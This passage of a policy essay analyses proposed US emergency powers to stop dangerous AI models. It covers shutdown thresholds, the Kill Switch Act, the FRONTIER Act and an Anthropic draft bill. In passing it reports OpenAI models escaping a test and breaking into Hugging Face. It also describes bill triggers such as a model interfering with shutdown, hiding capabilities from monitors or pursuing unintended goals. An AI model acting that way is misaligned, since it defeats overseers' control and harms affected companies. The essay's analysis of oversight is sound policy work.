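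The experiments also leave out much of what matters in securitization theory. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. This kept differences in style from affecting the results, but it also meant that they did not compare a minister's warning with an engineer's. The May experiment measured support for AI policies, but the article's main text doesn't report the result, so it doesn't establish whether frightened readers wanted to give the government more power. The headlines about existential risk also can't show whether people respond more strongly to a threat to their own country than to a threat to humanity.

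### Worry about AI and consent to a power

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That figure doesn't measure what those people would allow. Someone who sees a moderate risk might support mandatory testing but object to letting an official switch off the model they use at work.

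Voters passed 46 of 47 measures limiting data centers in November's elections, by Giella's count, and Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area. But people can object to a data center's noise or electricity use without fearing the AI models it runs.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring consent. In its experiment, participants in seven countries judged possible regulations with varying features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, participants preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Their preferences depended on how the AI was used. For example, they wanted government in charge of AI in policing but had no clear preference between government and private authority over AI in the workplace.

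People who thought AI was very risky, or who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation. Trust in government made no difference, which is surprising because securitization theory would suggest that people accept a warning more readily from a speaker they trust. Trust probably didn't matter here because regulation binds officials as well as companies, so even people who distrust the government can want it. It may well matter more when an official asks to act immediately on secret evidence.

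*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) relates people's trust in government and in AI companies to their views on stronger measures, namely slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. It uses a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023, three years before the government forced a model off the market. People who support a ban in principle may also still not want one official to decide when to impose it.

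These studies don't establish whom the public would trust in 2026 to judge that a model is dangerous, and neither survey compares scientists with companies and the government. An experiment could ask participants whether they would let the government suspend a model for 30 days, and randomly vary whether the warning came from the developer, the NSA or an independent scientist. Some participants should see test results that support the warning, and others results that undermine it. If both groups accepted the suspension equally often, public consent would offer little protection against a false alarm.

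### Senator Sanders's declaration

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". He warned that AI threatened the "very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He said Congress had to act urgently, and he proposed pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence as a way out. The speech therefore has the form the Copenhagen School describes, and because Sanders spoke for all of humanity, it was an attempt at macrosecuritization.

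Sanders's declaration had no legal effect. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders made a securitizing move that Congress has not accepted.

Sanders tried to persuade Congress by citing public opinion. He called November's votes on data centers an "unmistakable message", although those voters had not been asked about superintelligence. He also conceded that experts' fears might be "misplaced" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is more candid than most alarms, but it leaves out the harm a mistaken ban could do.

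Even if he succeeds, the theory may not fit well, because he asked Congress to pass a law by its usual procedure. A ban passed after months of hearings and a recorded vote would be ordinary politics, even if it began with a frightening speech. His chances will improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he is due to lead a committee that can hold hearings.

Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" bound federal agencies but did not identify a threat. Sanders described a threat to human survival, but his speech had no legal force. Neither gave any official a new power over an AI model. If Trump formally declared the threat Sanders described, he could gain emergency powers the same day, though mainly against foreign threats.

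## How proposed AI emergency powers would work

In 2026 legislators, campaigners and Anthropic proposed new ways to stop a dangerous AI model. Most of these would work against a domestic threat, unlike the emergency statutes American officials have now. Some would let an official act within hours, while others would require the official to persuade a judge first. Anyone drafting such a power has to decide how likely a danger must be before someone may order a shutdown.

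### How sure an official should be

Let C be the cost of shutting down a model that is in fact harmless, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous one running. If the model is dangerous with probability p, a shutdown has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The shutdown is the better choice when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has an 18 in 67 chance of being dangerous, or about 27%.

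Suppose also that a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful shutdown, so C is 1 and L is 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, and officials should shut down every flagged model even though most are harmless. Across the 1,000 models, this policy causes 49 units of harm from wrongful shutdowns and 40 from the two dangerous models that the test missed, for a total of 89. Never acting would cause 400 units, and shutting down every model would cause 980.

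Officials and companies can make biased decisions without lying about the test. An official with a grudge against one company might count only a tenth of that company's loss, which would lower his threshold to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. Since 2% of all models are dangerous, he would shut down the company's model without testing it. A company deciding about its own model has the opposite bias. If it counts only 2% of the harm to other people, L falls to 0.4, its threshold rises to about 71%, and it ignores the flag.

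A clean test result would lower the probability of danger to 2 in 933, or about 0.2%. That is below even the hostile official's threshold, so a law requiring him to test the model first would usually protect the company.

The calculation is weakest at L, because nobody can measure the harm from a disaster that hasn't happened. Someone who says that humanity's survival is at stake can make L as large as they like, which pushes the threshold toward zero. Legislators therefore need some limits that don't depend on an official's estimate of the harm, such as a time limit. Because C grows with the length of the shutdown, officials can justify a three-day pause to run a test on much weaker evidence than a three-month ban.

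The standard of proof matters too. A judge who asks whether a model is more likely than not to be dangerous applies a 50% threshold, which is right only if C and L are equal. In this example she would release every flagged model, because the chance of catastrophe is only 27%. A statute can avoid that result by requiring proof of a *risk* of catastrophe, which a 27% chance clearly is.

### Three drafts of a power to stop a model

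Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23. The same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create a broader system of audits and incident reports that includes an emergency power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that in October Politico obtained a confidential bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and that the company confirmed the draft was its own.

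| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
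| Proof | The secretary's determination | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A detailed case from the department, which the court judges without deference |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days at first |
| Court review | After the order | Only after a final order | Before the order |
| Remedy for error | Reconsideration within five days of a petition; appeal | Hearing and decision within 30 days of an application; rescission; lawsuit | The court weighs the harm an order would do before making one |

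### What has to happen first

The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident. Unintended conduct by a model qualifies if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. Incidents that require no damage include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Act sets no minimum severity for unintended goals, so a coding agent that ignored its user's instructions in order to finish a task faster could arguably qualify. The order must be proportionate, so the department ought to respond to such an event by suspending an account rather than shutting down the model.

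The trigger is broad, but it comes too late for the worst dangers. If evaluators found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the department could not act, because no incident would have occurred. The bill asks the department to consider requiring companies to be capable of a graduated response to a credible risk, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its skills or moving customers to an earlier version. But the department could order them to carry out such a response only after an incident.

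The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its text was completed on July 13, the last day of the break-in, before anyone had announced it. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models escaped from a test. The department could argue that the test ended once the models entered another company's systems. A harder problem is that the bill covers a company only for technology that it offers to others and that brings in at least $500 million a year, and OpenAI had never released the research model mainly responsible for the break-in.

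The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems because an emergency order can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Its incident-reporting rules are also better than California's, since they cover stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by renaming the system.

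The FRONTIER Act's trigger could cover harm that is years away. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, only the risk has to be present, so a model that might someday help a terrorist would already qualify. Judges might read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress would do better to specify which meaning it intends. If it wants officials to stop a model before its weights become public, it should say so directly, because nobody can show when a terrorist would use the weights.

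Safety advocates think the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the complaint valid and cites the Hugging Face incident, in which models broke into a company without coming near either threshold. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft's figures came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The advocates are right about laws that apply only after actual damage, but the thresholds matter less in a law about risk, because officials could use a small break-in as evidence that the same model might do much worse.

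The proposals also differ in which dangers they cover. According to Politico, as cited by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Before or after a judge

Anthropic has been asking since June for the government to have the power to block AI models. According to Parameter, the framework Anthropic published that month called for mandatory safety evaluations, independent oversight and federal authority to prevent high-risk deployments. The framework left the legal details for later. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework as an attempt to set the terms of the debate while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares.

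*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page October draft with an empty section for findings and several blanks for penalties. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would therefore cover more models than the Act, but make each one harder to stop.

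To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to the court, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. They would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since the department would already have had to show a risk of mass casualties, but the developer's lawyers could use the omission to argue against an order.

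Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake about a frontier model may be permanent, so officials should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the workplace law that Cimino had in mind, is more useful than either of them allowed. Under the act, the government asks a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing from the employer. Congress could copy this for AI. A judge on call could read the test results on a Friday night and halt the model until Wednesday. This would delay action by only a few hours, and an official motivated only by a grudge would have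 to make a written case to a judge who doesn't work for him.

The FRONTIER Act would make developers wait too long for judicial review. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, and no court could review the provisional order until the department had issued a final one.

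If the department let the provisional order lapse, no final order would exist, and the courts might never consider whether the provisional one was lawful. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit. The bill does let courts hear claims that the section itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. But a claim that one particular order punished a company for its speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon, may not fit that exception. This gap in court review is the bill's worst defect, and Congress could fix it by adding one sentence that allows a challenge from the first day.

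The Kill Switch Act would let a company petition the D.C. Circuit immediately, but it sets no deadline for a ruling and no end date for the order. If the company first asked the department to reconsider, the department would have five days to respond, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. Meanwhile, disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million per violation per day, with up to 10 years in prison for someone who willfully violates an order.

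California may act on its own. Governor Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to study a kill switch for frontier models, and the recommendations that followed favor shutting a model down first and reviewing the decision afterwards. Shutting down first is right when a model is attacking something, but harder to justify when it has only done badly on a test, unless the review comes within days. A state shutdown order would also affect users well beyond California, since a company can't easily switch off a model for Californians alone.

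The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but apparently not a state power to order a shutdown. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to revise this part after criticism. Cimino said that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down its models. That would not settle whether a state could order a company to use that capacity.

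### Halting a whole class of systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, Reason reported in November. Congress itself would declare every system that fits the description dangerous in advance, so officials would not need to find that a particular model was likely to hurt anyone.

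Such a ban removes most of an official's opportunity to favor one company over another, which is an advantage over emergency orders. It also makes the list of traits very important. Reason argues that the bill would criminalize AI systems that people use today. If so, C includes the loss of many useful products. Supporters can reply that L is human extinction, but under the formula that reply would justify banning almost anything. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Regulators could define that activity more easily than superintelligence, but they would have to decide how much help from AI is too much, since AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

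Public Citizen and other nonprofits want a court to do something similar without waiting for Congress. On November 12 they filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings about AI's danger to humanity.

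The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, which California's unfair-competition law has required of private parties since 2004. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice, but it would still have to persuade a judge to order a halt to an industry that Congress has chosen not to stop. Anthropic's draft would probably bar state courts from issuing such an order if Congress passed it unchanged.

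The lawsuit has one protection that both House bills lack. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A full bond would be far more than Public Citizen could pay, but judges can set a low one for a nonprofit. Separately, if the companies' frank warnings about risk become evidence for a shutdown, lawyers will advise executives to give fewer of them, and the public will hear less about real dangers.

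### The case against new emergency powers

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a Cato Institute article, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI could "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before any emergency has occurred. He is concerned about both state and federal officials. This concern is especially relevant to the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent risk, which would let a secretary call a distant possibility an emergency.

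But waiting for an actual emergency can mean acting only after the harm has happened, as the Kill Switch Act's trigger shows. Frazier's warning is a better argument for requiring stronger evidence than for waiting.

Another objection is that officials already have too much power over AI companies. Juan Londoño, also of Cato, writes in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish these companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making its own procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any attempt to do so outside that procedure.

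An official could get around this clause by citing another reason. In June the Commerce Department relied on foreign military intelligence, not a risk of mass casualties. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the official's real motive, and judges in the Pentagon case read the same evidence of motive differently. Still, some protection is better than none. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Officials who found the draft's court procedure too demanding could therefore use those powers again, as they did against Fable 5. Anthropic would then have weakened the lawful route while leaving open the one that had hurt it.

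Some critics doubt that a kill switch would be useful, even if it were used honestly. In an opinion article published by the University of Florida (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that the idea comes from science fiction and won't solve the problem that worries its supporters. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office answers that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Both can be right, because a hospital that depends on a model needs a backup whether the model stops by accident or because someone ordered it shut down. But testing can't replace a shutdown power, since somebody has to be able to act on a bad result.

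LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that the June order made federal legislation urgently necessary, whether or not the order was wise. This argument is persuasive because, without a statute, officials will keep adapting laws written for other purposes, with no time limits and little review.

### Safeguards against both errors

Emergency powers need different safeguards against hostile officials and complacent companies. An expiry date on a declaration limits how long a hostile official can use it, but it doesn't make a complacent company act on a warning.

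Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergencies should become harder to prolong the longer they last. A president could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months, and further two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, and finally 80% of the votes. Ackerman was writing about terrorist attacks. Fear is strongest just after an attack, and a government may later keep its powers out of habit.

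Ackerman's scheme would suit a general emergency over AI, such as one a president might declare under existing law. Congress can hardly end that kind of emergency without a two-thirds majority in each chamber, whereas under his scheme the emergency's supporters would have to find the votes to continue it. The scheme suits an order against a single model much less well. The model will be as dangerous in the eighth month as in the first, yet by then 21 senators could end the order, and the developer would know which senators to lobby. Ackerman could reply that a lasting danger calls for an ordinary law. That is reasonable if Congress can pass one in seven months, but it has not yet managed to do so for frontier AI.

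A simpler safeguard is to have an order expire unless there is a new finding of danger, as the FRONTIER Act does. The secretary can renew a final order every 90 days, but only based on the facts at that time. The order must also state what would end it, and the secretary must rescind it once the danger has passed. The weakness is that the same official who issues the order decides whether to renew it. States have faced this problem with governors. KBrite Radio, which campaigns for tighter limits in California, says that 36 other states limit how long an emergency declaration lasts, although in some the governor can renew it. The Center Square's *Bill limits governor's emergency powers* describes a California bill that would end an emergency after 90 days unless legislators extended it. For an order covering a single AI model, a judge would be better suited than a legislature to decide on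 renewal, because the question is mostly about evidence.

It is harder to invent a danger when one person finds it and another decides what to do about it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the company's petition to reconsider. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license verification organizations to assess the largest developers, and these organizations would have to show that they were independent of the industry. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that an organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. But the secretary could also act without a referral, or against the advice of the department's AI security chief.

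Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule but sets much weaker requirements for evaluators. They would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. An evaluator that depends on the company for income shares some of its bias, and a threshold near 71% might come to seem normal.

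A requirement to test an AI system before declaring it dangerous would restrain even a hostile official, but the FRONTIER Act's version is weak. Before making a final finding, the secretary must apply any relevant test methods that the department has published. If it has published none, no testing is required, so an official who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish. Provisional orders require no technical assessment. Congress could instead require the department to publish its methods by a fixed date and to run a quick version of the tests within a week of any provisional order.

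Published reasons let outsiders compare how an official treats different companies. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders and to describe and justify anything left out. Provisional orders go only to Congress, within three days, so the public might never see the reasons for a short shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but no public disclosure. *New CA Legislation to Restrain Governor's Use of Emergency Powers* (Grimes, 2026) describes a California bill that would make the governor justify bypassing the legislature in an emergency. Officials issuing an AI order could publish at least the type of danger, the date of the test and the kind of comparison with other models that was missing in June.

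Compensation would make officials count all of C. Ackerman wanted governments to pay innocent people they detained in an emergency, but neither House bill would compensate a company if officials shut down its harmless model. However, a department that paid for every false alarm from its own budget might become too reluctant to act. If it counted all of C and only a tenth of L, its threshold would be 1/3, and it would ignore a flag that meant a 27% chance of danger. In the example, about 73% of correct decisions to act on a flag would lead to a payment. It would be fairer to compensate a company only if a hearing found that officials lacked adequate evidence or skipped an available test, since a reasonable decision can still turn out to be wrong.

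None of these measures helps when officials ignore a true alarm. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator's referral goes to the secretary "for consideration", and the sponsors' summary includes no deadline for an answer. A duty to respond would require the secretary to accept or reject each referral in writing within, say, three days, and to send the reasons to Congress. The secretary could still reject a referral, but could not later claim that nobody had raised the problem. Companies should have the same duty toward their own safety staff, because the warnings at OpenAI in June and July reached people who didn't recognize what they meant. Limiting the duty to reports from licensed evaluators and named employees would keep officials from being overwhelmed by complaints.

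### The case for deference

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that most such safeguards are a mistake. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act faster and in secret. Judges, they say, have no special skill at weighing security against liberty. They also doubt that officials panic more than other people, or that emergency powers generally outlast their emergencies. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that presidents fear voters and public opinion more than statutes, so an elaborate set of rules like Ackerman's would fail when it was needed.

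The worked example partly supports them. The total loss is 89 when an honest official acts on every flag, and it would rise to 400 if a judge blocked each of those orders because the model was probably harmless. But their argument depends on the official being honest and well informed. An official who shut down every model would cause a loss of 980, which is worse than never acting.

Their point about information is also weaker for AI than for terrorism. Intelligence agencies usually know more about a suspected plot than a judge does, and often more than anyone outside the plot. The developer and its evaluators know the most about a frontier model, and in June the government began with a report from one of Anthropic's business partners. A judge who can question both sides' engineers may soon understand the danger better than the official who issued the order. Public opinion is also a poor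 check, because voters can't judge classified test results and most of them lose little when one company's model goes offline.

Deferring to the official makes the most sense in the first few days, when a judge has little to add and delay could be fatal. After that, the official's advantage in speed no longer justifies leaving the decision unexamined.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these powers exists yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and the bill appears to have gone no further. The Kill Switch Act has not advanced either. The superintelligence ban is still in a Senate committee, no member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft, and the nonprofits filed their lawsuit only a few weeks ago. California's recommendations would probably need a new law to take effect.

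A separate Senate bill came closer to agreement among senior members of both parties. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report from Punchbowl, the senators put the bill on hold after disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted AI developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. If the report is accurate, Anthropic helped to delay a power to block dangerous models after asking for one itself. It may have had good reasons, since giving a standing injunction power to the department that shut down Fable 5 would alarm any developer, but Anthropic would also be among the first companies the power restrained.

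The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control. Until one becomes law, a commerce secretary who wants to stop a model quickly can still send the kind of letter that Anthropic received in June.
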